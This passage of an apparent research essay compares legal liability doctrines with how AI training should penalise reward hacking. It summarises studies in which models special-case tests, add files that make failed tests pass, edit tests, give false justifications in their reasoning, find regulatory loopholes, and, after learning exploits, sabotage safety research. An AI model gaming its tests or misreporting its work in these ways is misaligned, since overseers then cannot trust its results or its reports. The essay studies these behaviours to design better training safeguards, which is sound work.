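Other experiments keep the exploit and change whether it is allowed. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes one that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025. Models that learned exploits in coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt presented exploits as acceptable, the models still used them but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This technique, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

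Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the prompt mentioned ways to cheat, such as special-casing or ending the program before any test could fail. They then measured misbehaviour in unrelated situations, including one where the model is a trading assistant that can increase its own influence by framing a colleague for a compliance violation. They averaged ten measures into one score, with higher scores for worse behaviour.

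Models that learned the exploits without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those that learned them with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit.

This looks like a mental element. The exploit is the same in both cases (X = 1), but permission seems to change K from 1 to 0. The law similarly distinguishes a thief from someone who takes a bicycle believing the owner has agreed. A model that learns to do what it believes is forbidden may be learning something broader than the exploit, such as a general willingness to act against its designers.

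Jose and Stastny, however, mention another outside replication that found no measurable benefit from permission. Other researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b to exploit a varied set of coding tasks and saw almost no wider misbehaviour, so there was little for permission to prevent. When they continued training with a prompt that called exploits a clear sign of a misaligned model, the models soon went back to exploiting, and their behaviour elsewhere barely changed.

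If K explains the effect of permission, changing what the model believes about exploits should work too. Jose and Stastny tested this by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that present exploits as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described exploits favourably, defended this opinion in debates and judged its own exploits more kindly. But once it had learned to exploit, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. The documents alone had raised one of the ten measures, but the gap remained when Jose and Stastny excluded it.

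They conclude that the implanted belief was shallow. They think the model already associated exploits with misbehaviour from its original training, and that the documents were too few to undo this. A different set of documents did create a new association, between exploiting tests and judging actions by their consequences. The mental-element explanation could therefore still be right, but only if the model's professed opinion did not guide its learning. In that case, designers should not excuse an exploit because the model seems to sincerely think it is acceptable.

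### Permission as a cue

Permission might also work without changing any belief. Training could link the exploit to the instruction, so that the model uses the exploit only when the prompt contains a similar instruction.

The meaning of the instruction matters to some extent. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports training a small Qwen model entirely on examples of exploits. Four of the instructions tested encouraged exploiting, and with two of them the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. Four instructions on unrelated subjects worked much less well.

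But the exploit remains available. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on examples of special-casing in short Python problems. The table shows the share of new problems on which the model special-cased. For the last row, they paired the exploits with an instruction that asked for them and mixed in honest examples under other prompts.

| Training | Without the instruction | With the instruction or a close variant |
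|---|---|---|
| No special-casing examples | not reported | 31.5% |
| Examples without the instruction | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| Examples with the instruction | 4.9% | 75.6% |

The model had learned to special-case, despite the low rate of 4.9%. The last column shows that the instruction now produces special-casing more than twice as often as in the untrained model. Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar split in the Countdown puzzle and described the exploit as depending on the prompt.

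In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used inoculation prompting on examples of other bad behaviour, such as insecure code and obvious lies. Prompts worded like the permission used in training could then set off wider misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite. A person who had acted only because they had permission would stop when told it no longer applied. The effect on the models was weaker when they trained on answers they had written themselves, as they do in reinforcement learning, but it did not disappear.

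A cue for misbehavior can form even when a model was never given permission to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. The model then misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions, but the rate was 25% when they asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that bring the behaviour back most strongly are those that put the model in an internal state close to the one produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicts the effect better than similarity in wording does. The result fits a learned cue well, but it doesn't rule out a mental element, because a model's representation of an act as permitted would also be part of its internal state.

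### Instructions that forbid the exploit

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models on difficult programming problems, using five versions of the prompt. Every version described three ways to fool the tests. One asked the model to exploit the tests, another told it that passing was the only goal, and a third was neutral. The other two forbade exploits, and one of these added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. The scoring program rewarded exploits in all five versions.

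All four models learned to exploit under every instruction. Prohibiting exploits delayed them and modestly reduced them, but almost all passing solutions were still exploits. A prohibition is therefore weak protection when exploits are still rewarded.

The instructions had a larger effect on the models' reasoning. The table gives the percentage of exploits openly acknowledged in that reasoning, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8.

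| Model | Invited | Only goal is to pass | Neutral | Forbidden | Forbidden as misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 |

A prohibition gives the model notice, but in three of these models it also removed much of the direct evidence of knowledge. The smaller Qwen model often described its exploits as legitimate, or even as a way of preventing exploits. It still correctly identified the same methods as exploits when Hu and colleagues asked it factual questions, and it gave the false justification mainly when they asked about its own use of them. A reader who relied on its reasoning might conclude that it had made an honest mistake.

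To study how exploits spread, Hu and colleagues used models that had learned about the exploits from invented documents and then trained under a prompt that didn't mention them. These experiments did not compare permission with prohibition. The researchers showed other agents a few of these models' passing solutions to different tasks, presented as reference work from the team. The exploit that spread most added a file that made failed tests appear as passed. After seeing ten such references, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited the tests in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%.

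Whether an exploit spreads further depends partly on how often agents succeed honestly. Hu and colleagues derive a growth factor for the share of exploits among passing solutions, when that share is still small:

g = kθ/u.

Here k is the number of references an agent sees, θ is the chance that it copies the exploit when exactly one reference contains it, and u is its honest success rate when none does. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has g = 0.625, and the exploit dies out. At a 25% success rate, g is 2, and the share initially doubles with each agent that passes on its solutions.

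In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, where each agent used the previous one's solutions, the comments defending the exploit also became more common and more persuasive. An agent late in such a chain could resemble the misled shipping agent, relying on a false explanation that looked genuine. A knowledge requirement would then excuse more agents as the explanations became more convincing, even though the exploit stayed the same.

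### Excusing exploits or changing their context

These experiments are evidence against judging attempts by the final solution alone. They do not support excusing exploits that the model failed to recognize, because those exploits would then keep their full reward. Inoculation prompting comes close to testing this case. It gives the model permission to use the exploit, so the model has no reason to regard it as unwanted, and the model learns it anyway. In the experiment by Africa and Holmes, special-casing returned on three-quarters of problems when the instruction was restored. If designers can identify an exploit, they have good reason to withhold its reward whatever the model knew.

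Permission is more useful for exploits that designers cannot identify. If a detector catches 80% of exploits, training still rewards the other 20%, and the prompt may affect whether the model also learns to defy its designers. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation prompting as protection in this way, as part of high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. But permission can make exploits more frequent during training and can reduce honest performance, so it is harder to justify when the detector misses very little.

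Using permission in this way doesn't require designers to establish what the model knew in each attempt. They choose one prompt for a whole set of tasks, as an owner might announce in advance that anyone may borrow the bicycle. They can also change the prompt between producing an attempt and training on it, as the researchers did with GPT-4o-mini. Africa and Holmes describe a method that makes the opposite change, producing answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then training on them under a prompt that permits it. For the shipping task, designers would warn the agent against special-casing while it worked, then replace the warning with permission in the training examples. The agent would learn to follow the tariff even when the prompt allowed it to do otherwise.

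## What strict penalties cost in creative solutions

A penalty for exploits can also remove good solutions that resemble them. Suppose the shop now gets its shipping charges from a carrier's slow database and asks the agent to make the function faster. The agent stores the charges for the fifty most common weights in a table, refreshes it every night, and queries the database only for other weights. A detector for special-casing finds fifty stored answers to particular inputs and labels the solution an exploit. If the carrier changes its prices only at night, this is a false positive, because every customer pays the right charge and sees it sooner.

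If the carrier sometimes raises its prices at noon, the table will be out of date until midnight. The shop never said whether it would accept a few hours of old prices in return for speed. Until it decides, even a perfect detector couldn't correctly label the solution as an exploit or as legitimate. A strict rule that penalizes whatever the detector flags would then rule out the new solution by default, without the shop having made that choice.

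### The novelty threshold

Suppose the conventional solution earns 1.0, the faster one earns 1.3, and a wrongly applied penalty subtracts 3. If the detector flags the new solution with probability f, that solution earns an average of 1.3 − 3f, which exceeds 1.0 only if

f < (1.3 − 1.0)/3 = 0.1.

Training will therefore steer the model away from the new solution once the detector wrongly flags it more than 10% of the time, even though the new solution is always better. If the detector sometimes flags the conventional solution too, the 10% limit applies to the difference between the two rates.

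The limit depends on how the gain from novelty compares with the penalty. A penalty that only withholds the reward of 1.3 raises the limit to 23%, while a penalty of 6 lowers it to 5%. With pass-or-fail scoring, both solutions earn 1, so any extra risk of a penalty makes the new one the worse choice. *Torts v. Technology* (Henderson, 2016) cites the limited liability of shareholders as a rule that encourages innovative risk-taking. A similar cap on penalties in training would protect exploits as well as new solutions.

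A detector's low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate for unusual solutions. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 honest attempts take an unusual route, and the detector wrongly flags 8 of those 20 and 12 of the other 980. Its false-positive rate is 2% overall but 40% for unusual solutions, four times the 10% limit.

Chance can also eliminate a new solution whose false-positive rate is below the limit. At a rate of 5%, the solution earns 1.15 on average, so training should favor it. But there is a 23% chance that the detector flags at least one of the first five tries, which brings their average to 0.7 or less. Training then makes the solution rarer, so the model has fewer chances to discover that it earns more on average. Designers may never notice the loss because, unlike an exploit that the detector misses, a solution the model has stopped trying doesn't appear in the transcripts.

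A recognition test would discourage fewer new solutions, because designers would penalize a flagged attempt only if there were also evidence that the system recognized it as contrary to their wishes. The agent that built the table did not think this, though a reader might mistake a comment in its code such as "quick hack for speed" for evidence that it did. If the test clears four in five of the wrongly flagged cases, the new solution earns 1.3 − 0.6f on average, and the limit rises to 50%.

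The same test excuses exploits that the system did not recognize as exploits. Suppose an exploit also earns 1.3 and the detector catches half of them. Under strict liability, an exploit averages −0.2. If the penalty also requires recognition, and the designers can prove recognition for a share k of the exploits caught, the average is 1.3 − 1.5k. This exceeds the conventional solution's 1.0 whenever k is below 20%, so training would favour any kind of exploit that the system rarely recognizes.

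### Discovery or defect

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of computer-evolved designs that surprised the researchers. In digital evolution, a program makes many randomly altered copies of a candidate design, scores each one and breeds from the best. Nothing in this process can represent what the researchers want, so it can't recognize when a design departs from their intent. The researchers could judge each surprise only by comparing it with their own purpose.

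One team wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage, so it used simulated evolution to build a large collection of gaits. The program searched for the fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. It found a gait even for the case in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

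In another experiment, researchers used the same algorithm to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the arm learned to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open and left the box firmly held.

In both experiments, the researchers ruled out the usual method and evolution produced another way to do the job. Lehman and colleagues class the elbow-walking as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations, but they list the forced grip among the exploited bugs and flaws and describe it as "undermining the experimenters' intent". The walking team wanted variety, so an extra gait was welcome. If the other team had been looking for ways to cope with a broken gripper, the forced grip would probably have been its best result.

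The elbow-walking robot also shows how easily a strict detector could have rejected a discovery. It met the condition only because the scoring program ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had settled into its gait. The researchers had left out that period deliberately, but a detector that looked for solutions relying on gaps in the scoring would still have flagged the robot.

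Suspicion is an equally poor basis for penalties. A program evolved to solve a multiplexer problem, in which it must forward the correct one of several input signals, used fewer rules than seemed possible. The researchers expected to find a bug in the scoring, but when they tested the program on every possible input, it was always right. It had saved rules by relying on the order in which the computer evaluated them. In 1997 another researcher rightly became suspicious when software for braking aircraft on a carrier was nearly perfect almost at once. The software applied forces so large that the simulator's calculation overflowed and recorded a force of zero. A penalty for results that look too good would have removed both programs, though only the second exploited an error in its simulator.

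In these anecdotes, experts who had designed the task sometimes needed further tests to tell a discovery from a defect. They aren't evidence of how often a surprising solution is legitimate, because researchers submitted the anecdotes for being memorable.

### When custom defines carelessness

A fault standard isn't necessarily better for new methods than strict liability. Courts often judge negligence by what others in the same trade do. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that relying on custom in this way taxes innovators and subsidizes those who copy conventional technology.

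Parchomovsky and Stein give the example of Jane, a physician who invents a new way to stabilize the heads of patients with back injuries after car accidents. Her method causes permanent spinal damage in 2% of patients, while the customary treatment does so in 5% and costs the same. In their view, doctors who use the customary treatment may successfully defend every lawsuit because they did what doctors normally do, while those who use Jane's method may have to compensate every patient it injures.

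Rules of evidence also put innovators at a disadvantage. Many American states exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, so an innovator may be unable to show a jury why a new method is safer. When an accident is unusual enough to suggest negligence by itself, a defendant can rebut that inference by showing that they took conventional precautions, but novel ones may not be enough. Parchomovsky and Stein predict that innovators will respond by making small improvements to accepted methods and avoiding more radical changes. They reason from legal doctrine and do not claim that tort law stops all innovation.

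They propose that courts either abandon the special status of custom and compare costs and benefits, or keep that status and extend it to innovations.

Jane's example also supports an argument for strict liability. Suppose each injury causes a loss of 100. The table shows what a doctor can expect to pay per patient under three rules, once both treatments are available.

| Rule | Customary treatment | Jane's method |
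|---|---|---|
| Negligence judged by custom | 0 | 2 |
| Negligence judged by costs and benefits | 5 | 0 |
| Strict liability | 5 | 2 |

Negligence judged by custom makes the safer method more expensive for the doctor, while a cost-benefit test and strict liability make it cheaper. The cost-benefit test works only if the court learns that the injury rates are 5% and 2%. Under strict liability, a doctor who adopts Jane's method saves 3 per patient, and Jane does not have to persuade anyone that it is reasonable.

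In training, a strict rule about results would likewise apply regardless of method. Designers could compare the shipping function's charges with the carrier's for thousands of weights, including many outside the original tests. If the charges match, the agent keeps its reward, however strange its code looks.

This advantage disappears if the detector's output depends on how familiar the method looks. A detector trained on ordinary solutions, or a language model that compares each attempt with a reference answer, sets X by custom, so even a strict rule then burdens new methods. Product liability has a similar weakness, according to Parchomovsky and Stein, because courts consult industry custom to decide whether a design is defective.

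Tests of results also have limits. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. More tests on the same bench would not have revealed these problems. For the multiplexer, the researchers could try every input, but few tasks allow that. Even accurate labels for successful exploits did not reliably stop Wong and colleagues' model from learning to redefine its tests, so designers may still want to forbid some acts.

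### What happened to medical implants

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the effect of a sudden rise in legal risk. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt. Its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. Suppliers of both materials then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including products that had caused no trouble.

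Galasso and Luo examined American medical-device patents filed from 1985 to 1995. They used a difference-in-differences approach, comparing the change in implant patenting after 1990 with the change for other devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on other products. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices.

The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, so an existing decline is an unlikely explanation. Falling demand is also unlikely to explain the whole result, because patenting by American firms fell relative to that of foreign firms, which faced similar changes in demand but had better access to foreign polymers. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later.

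Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the benefit of fewer defective implants, so we cannot conclude from the figure that the liability did more harm than good.

The suppliers' choice resembles the novelty threshold. Implants brought them a small part of their revenue and a large, unpredictable risk, so they gave up the revenue. Similarly, training discourages a solution that could earn a bonus of 0.3 when it brings too great a chance of losing 3. The comparison is limited because the suppliers left after foreseeing lawsuits, while a model changes only through updates. A training penalty might also discourage harmless behaviour that resembles its target. Khalifa and colleagues' penalty for tampering with files made special-casing rarer on other tasks, so a penalty for special-casing might make legitimate tables of stored answers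 rarer.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Galasso and Luo report that the two earlier large studies, one of them their own, found that higher liability was associated on average with more research spending and more patents. Liability makes risky products less profitable, but it also increases demand for safer ones. A penalty for exploits can have the same benefit in training, because it makes the exploit less attractive relative to every honest solution, including new ones, as long as the detector does not also flag honest solutions.

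Galasso and Luo found a narrower effect in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026). When a category of medical device faced lawsuits, the sued firms and others in that category introduced fewer new products. New products did not decline in other categories, and the firms' patenting did not slow. The implant case therefore looks extreme, in that those facing the risk had little to gain from the innovation and could easily stop supporting it.

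### Rules written afterwards

Lawmakers often decide that a method is a loophole only after people have used it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied this with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments in which a model plans how to score well under a body of rules. Thirty-two of the environments come from real regulations whose loopholes became public and prompted changes. The researchers removed those changes and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the earlier rules.

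The prompt explained the rules and scoring and asked for a high-scoring plan, but did not mention loopholes. Another language model simulated the outcome and calculated the score. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, the researchers added a prohibition to the next prompt, and any later plan that broke it scored 0.

A plan matched a real change if it used a loophole the change was written to close. On average, the trained model's plans matched 61.25% of the changes in each environment, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched at least one change. Training was only partly responsible, since the same number of plans from the untrained model matched 53.75% of the changes, and the model may have read about these loopholes beforehand. In 20 environments set in invented worlds, the untrained model scored 60.6% and the trained model 52.1%. The results more strongly support the claim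 that an ordinary request for a high score can produce loopholes than the claim that training teaches models to find them.

The environment based on the Hatch–Waxman Act, a US law on generic drugs, shows how the label can change over time. The model first delayed a competitor's generic drug with several 30-month stays, the automatic postponements that follow a patent lawsuit. Congress limited these to one per application in 2003. The model then used payments to settle such lawsuits and keep the generic off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later strategies included "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly different version of its drug before the generic arrives. Bills to ban this were still pending in 2026. Liu and colleagues caution that the model will not always find loopholes in historical order.

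A strict penalty based on 2002 law would therefore not have applied to repeated stays, but one based on 2004 law would have. Designers would have to decide whether to penalize product hopping before Congress decided whether to prohibit it. They would also have to judge strategies that match no recorded change, which made up 12.8% of the distinct strategies in the historical environments. Some of these may be loopholes that nobody has closed, while others may be acceptable or unworkable.

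Whether a solution counts as an exploit can also depend on whose purpose is considered. In an environment about air travel, the model earned points for getting a traveller to a destination cheaply. It recommended "hidden-city" tickets, where the traveller books a cheaper flight to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. Liu and colleagues count this as a loophole because airlines changed their terms to stop it. The designers of a travel assistant might consider it excellent service, or they might forbid it because the airline could confiscate the customer's miles.

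A recognition test would treat these cases leniently. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It did well when a plan raised obvious legal or ethical issues but badly when the loophole lay in an ambiguous procedure. The model made this judgement afterwards, so the figure is only a rough guide to what such a test might excuse. Suppose a detector flags 100 unusual attempts, of which 20 are legitimate and 80 are exploits. A test that cleared four-fifths of the legitimate attempts would save 16 good solutions. If the model recognized only 37% of the exploits, the test would also excuse about 50 of them.

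Designers still have to decide what to penalize, however large the penalty is. Liu and colleagues multiplied the deductions in each environment by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. The deductions were for bad outcomes such as a suspended account, so a plan that avoided them incurred no deduction. In the worked example, a penalty 20 times as large would lower the tolerable false-positive rate for a new solution from 10% to 0.5%.

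Designers who haven't decided how to judge an attempt can leave it out of the update, or give it the average score of the other attempts in its group so that the update neither encourages nor discourages it. Once they decide, they can score it and all similar attempts by the same rule. Most legal systems don't allow punishment under a law passed after the act, but a training update works even if the rule was written after the attempt. The main drawbacks are delay and the time people must spend deciding, though an agent that reported its own unusual steps would make these cases easier to find.

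The wording of the decision also matters. When Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five environments, the model kept finding loopholes as the prohibitions accumulated. The drug-patent environment ended with 64 loopholes and 58 prohibitions. Many prohibitions described how a plan looked, so the model reworded later plans and kept the same mechanism. If the shop decided against old prices but banned only tables of stored charges, an agent could save the same charges in another form. Requiring that every customer pay the carrier's current price would rule out both and still allow a faster method that charged that price.

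## Defences for care, honest mistake and disclosure

An agent that reports a faulty test or an unusual shortcut gives its designers a chance to decide what they want before they score its behaviour. Training will encourage such reports only if it rewards them more than silence. Legal systems face a similar problem with polluters and others whose conduct officials can rarely observe. Their solutions include defences for people who took care or made an honest mistake, and lower penalties for those who report themselves.

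### Due diligence and the burden of proof

In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie*, the Supreme Court of Canada placed strict liability between true crimes, which require a guilty mind, and absolute liability, which allows no excuse. Pollution and other public-welfare offences belong in this middle category unless the legislature has clearly chosen another.

An accused person can establish the defence of reasonable care by showing either that they reasonably believed facts that would have made the act innocent, as with the misled shipping agent, or that they took all reasonable steps to avoid the event.

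The judges considered two main arguments for absolute liability. The first is that people take more care when no excuse is available. The judges replied that nobody had produced evidence for this, and that someone who already takes every reasonable precaution is unlikely to add more. But they overlooked the activity level, since an actor who can't be more careful can still act less often. The second argument is that proving fault takes too much time and money. The judges answered that courts hear evidence of care anyway when they choose a sentence. A training program that subtracts the same penalty for every exploit has no sentencing stage, so its designers do avoid the work of assessing fault.

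The accused has to prove they took care because usually only they know what precautions they took, especially if they are a large company. Kehoe's *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences* discusses an Ontario appeal ruling that this burden violates the presumption of innocence. According to the Criminal Law Notebook, an online guide to Canadian law, the accused still bears the burden.

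A coding agent has less private evidence than a company, because designers usually have a log of its commands and can check whether it opened the exceptions file. The log may not show why the agent added the line. Designers could require the agent to name the entry it is relying on before it departs from the tariff. The agent can do this in one sentence, and designers can look the entry up. They should not accept a confident explanation without such a reference, because training would then reward confident explanations.

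Under the judgment, a city also cannot avoid responsibility by hiring a contractor because, unlike a householder who pays for garbage collection, it can control the contractor's work through the contract or its by-laws. An employer charged over an employee's act can show due diligence by proving that it set up a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to make it work. By the same test, an agent that delegates the shipping function to a second agent should review the code if it can, not just check that the tests pass.

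### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

In *He Kaw Teh v The Queen* (1985), the High Court of Australia heard the appeal of a man convicted of importing and possessing 2.78 kilograms of heroin, who said he hadn't known he had it. The court held that for such a grave offence, judges must presume that the prosecution has to prove knowledge and intent, as Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *He Kaw Teh v R* (1985) summarizes. Justice Dawson added that a mistaken belief does not have to be reasonable in such a case, because an accused who honestly believed something inconsistent with the required intent lacked the guilty mind.

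Mistake is a defence to a strict-liability offence only if it is reasonable as well as honest. The Canadian judgment describes a speeding case, *R. v. Hickey*, in which the driver relied on a speedometer that a police test later showed to be faulty. One Ontario court set aside his conviction because his mistake was honest and reasonable. A higher court restored it, holding that speeding was an absolute-liability offence and so his mistake was no defence.

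The careless shipping agent makes an honest but unreasonable mistake when it assumes that 2.5 kilograms is an exception and doesn't open the file. If any sincere belief counts as an excuse, this one raises the agent's score from −0.5 to 1, so training would make the belief more common whether or not it was true. If the belief must also have reasonable grounds, the agent has to do something to earn the excuse, such as opening the file. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer the stricter defence even if they don't care about blaming the agent.

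### Giving the agent a way to stop

In the shipping function example, a due-diligence rule would not penalize an agent that flagged the faulty test and stopped, asked the shop and waited for an answer, or followed the tariff and reported that the test contradicts it. None of these agents has committed an exploit, so they don't strictly need a defence. But they fail the test and score 0, while an undetected exploit scores 1. Besides withholding the penalty, designers therefore have to give some credit for stopping or reporting.

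*ImpossibleBench* shows how much an acceptable way to stop can matter. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects. A "one-off" change replaces one expected result with a wrong one, as in the shipping test. A "conflicting" change adds a second test that requires a different result for the same input. The benchmark has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks, each in both versions. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the original solution or the unchanged code could pass.

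The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

The researchers also varied the conditions:

- **Wording.** On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.
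- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but lowered scores on ordinary tasks. Making them read-only restored those scores and prevented editing, but not special-casing. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests.
- **Repeated submissions.** Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

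In the most relevant experiment, the researchers let the models submit a phrase that asked for human intervention and ended the run. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while scores on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. The original prompt had already told the models to stop at a faulty test, but it gave them no recognized way to do so, and they were asked to try again after each failed submission. Much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models therefore seems to have depended on the lack of a recognized way to stop.

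The exit option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it is not a complete remedy. It also worked best on conflicting tests, which are logically impossible to pass honestly. A test like the shop's contradicts only the written tariff, so the agent has to decide whether the test or the tariff is wrong.

These models were tested but not trained afterward. If designers trained a model on the same tasks and gave requests for help a score of 0, exploits would score higher, and the model would learn to stop asking.

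### What a report should cost

An agent that has already used an exploit can still disclose it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how much an authority should reduce the penalty for people who report their own offences.

Suppose 1,000 factories each have an opportunity to discharge waste illegally. The authority inspects 20% of them at a cost of 5 each, and fines those it catches 100. The expected fine is 20, so a factory discharges waste only if it gains at least that much. Suppose 300 factories do. The authority's 200 inspections cost 1,000 in total.

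Now the authority offers a fine of 20 to any factory that reports itself, and inspects 20% of the others. The 300 factories that discharge waste lose nothing on average by reporting. Discharging waste still costs 20, so deterrence is unchanged, but the authority inspects only 20% of the remaining 700 factories, which costs 700 instead of 1,000. Factories that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay 20 for certain instead of facing a one-in-five chance of paying 100.

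In the notation used for training penalties, where d is the chance of detection and p the full penalty, the reduced penalty is

r = dp.

With d = 0.5 and p = 1.5, an unreported exploit earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 on average, and a reported one earns exactly 0.25. Exploits are no more attractive than before, and the designers find out about the faulty test. Scores also vary less, because a reported exploit can't escape detection and keep the full reward.

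The designers may dislike leaving the agent even 0.25 for an exploit it has admitted. If they withhold the whole reward, a reported exploit earns 0, and training will favour silence unless the detection rate times the full penalty (dp) is at least 1. At a 50% detection rate, the full penalty must be at least 2. The designers could also give 0.5 to an agent that flags the faulty test without exploiting it, which would make flagging better than either a reported or an unreported exploit.

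An agent might admit to a minor fault, such as a clumsy comment, in the hope that nobody notices a serious one, such as rewritten tests. Kaplow and Shavell address this problem in a version of their model with several offences of different seriousness. The authority most often inspects people who report nothing, less often inspects those who confess to lesser offences, and does not inspect those who admit to an offence carrying the highest reporting penalty. Designers who stopped checking an agent after any admission would encourage it to confess to something trivial.

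Training can reinforce only the reports that a model actually makes, so designers may need to ask for one after every attempt.

### Confessions with a separate reward

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a "confession" after its main answer. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

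In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence and presented them all as correct, although some were wrong. In its confession, it said it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average rate of false negatives was 4.4%. OpenAI defines a false negative as a case where the model disobeys an instruction and then does not confess. By that definition, the figure appears to be a share of all answers, not of violations. If the model had disobeyed in 20% of its answers, for instance, a 4.4% rate would mean that it did not confess to 22% of its violations. The announcement gives no average rate for false positives, where the model obeyed but confessed anyway.

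The researchers also trained a model against a weak judge that it could fool. The model's main answers seemed to improve but became less accurate, while its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that convinces the judge. This was a small proof of concept, so the result may not hold in larger-scale training.

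Most of the violations that confessions missed occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions should therefore expose a shipping agent that knowingly broke the rules more reliably than one that was careless or misled. They provide evidence about whether the agent recognized its violation, but they are a poor substitute for an exploit detector.

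Four OpenAI researchers compared the method to an "anonymous tip line", in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). They noted that, unlike with real tip lines, a model that reports itself is rewarded for doing so and keeps whatever it earned by misbehaving. In the factory example, this would be like paying polluters to report themselves and charging no fine. Yet the reward for confessing does not add to the incentive to exploit, provided that an honest confession about a legitimate answer earns just as much. The same detector still checks the main answer, and the same penalty applies.

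The arrangement works only while designers keep the two rewards separate. If they lower the reward for an attempt because the model confessed to an exploit, the model has a reason to conceal the next one. They can instead use the confession to repair the faulty test, so that training no longer rewards the exploit.

### Flagging everything

If disclosure reduces a penalty, an agent might learn to disclose things that never happened. Kaplow and Shavell's treatment of mistaken inspections shows when an agent would gain from doing this. Suppose inspectors visit 20% of factories, wrongly accuse 10% of the innocent ones they visit and miss 10% of the guilty ones, and the fine for an accused factory is 100. A guilty factory that stays silent can expect to pay 18 (20% × 90% × 100), and an innocent one 2 (20% × 10% × 100). If the fine for reporting a violation is between 2 and 18, only guilty factories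 report. If it is below 2, innocent factories also do better by reporting a violation.

A fine just above 2 would still separate the two groups, but it would hardly deter anyone, because the cost of breaking the law is the difference between what guilty and innocent factories expect to pay. That difference is 16 with a reporting fine of 18, but only 3 with a fine of 5.

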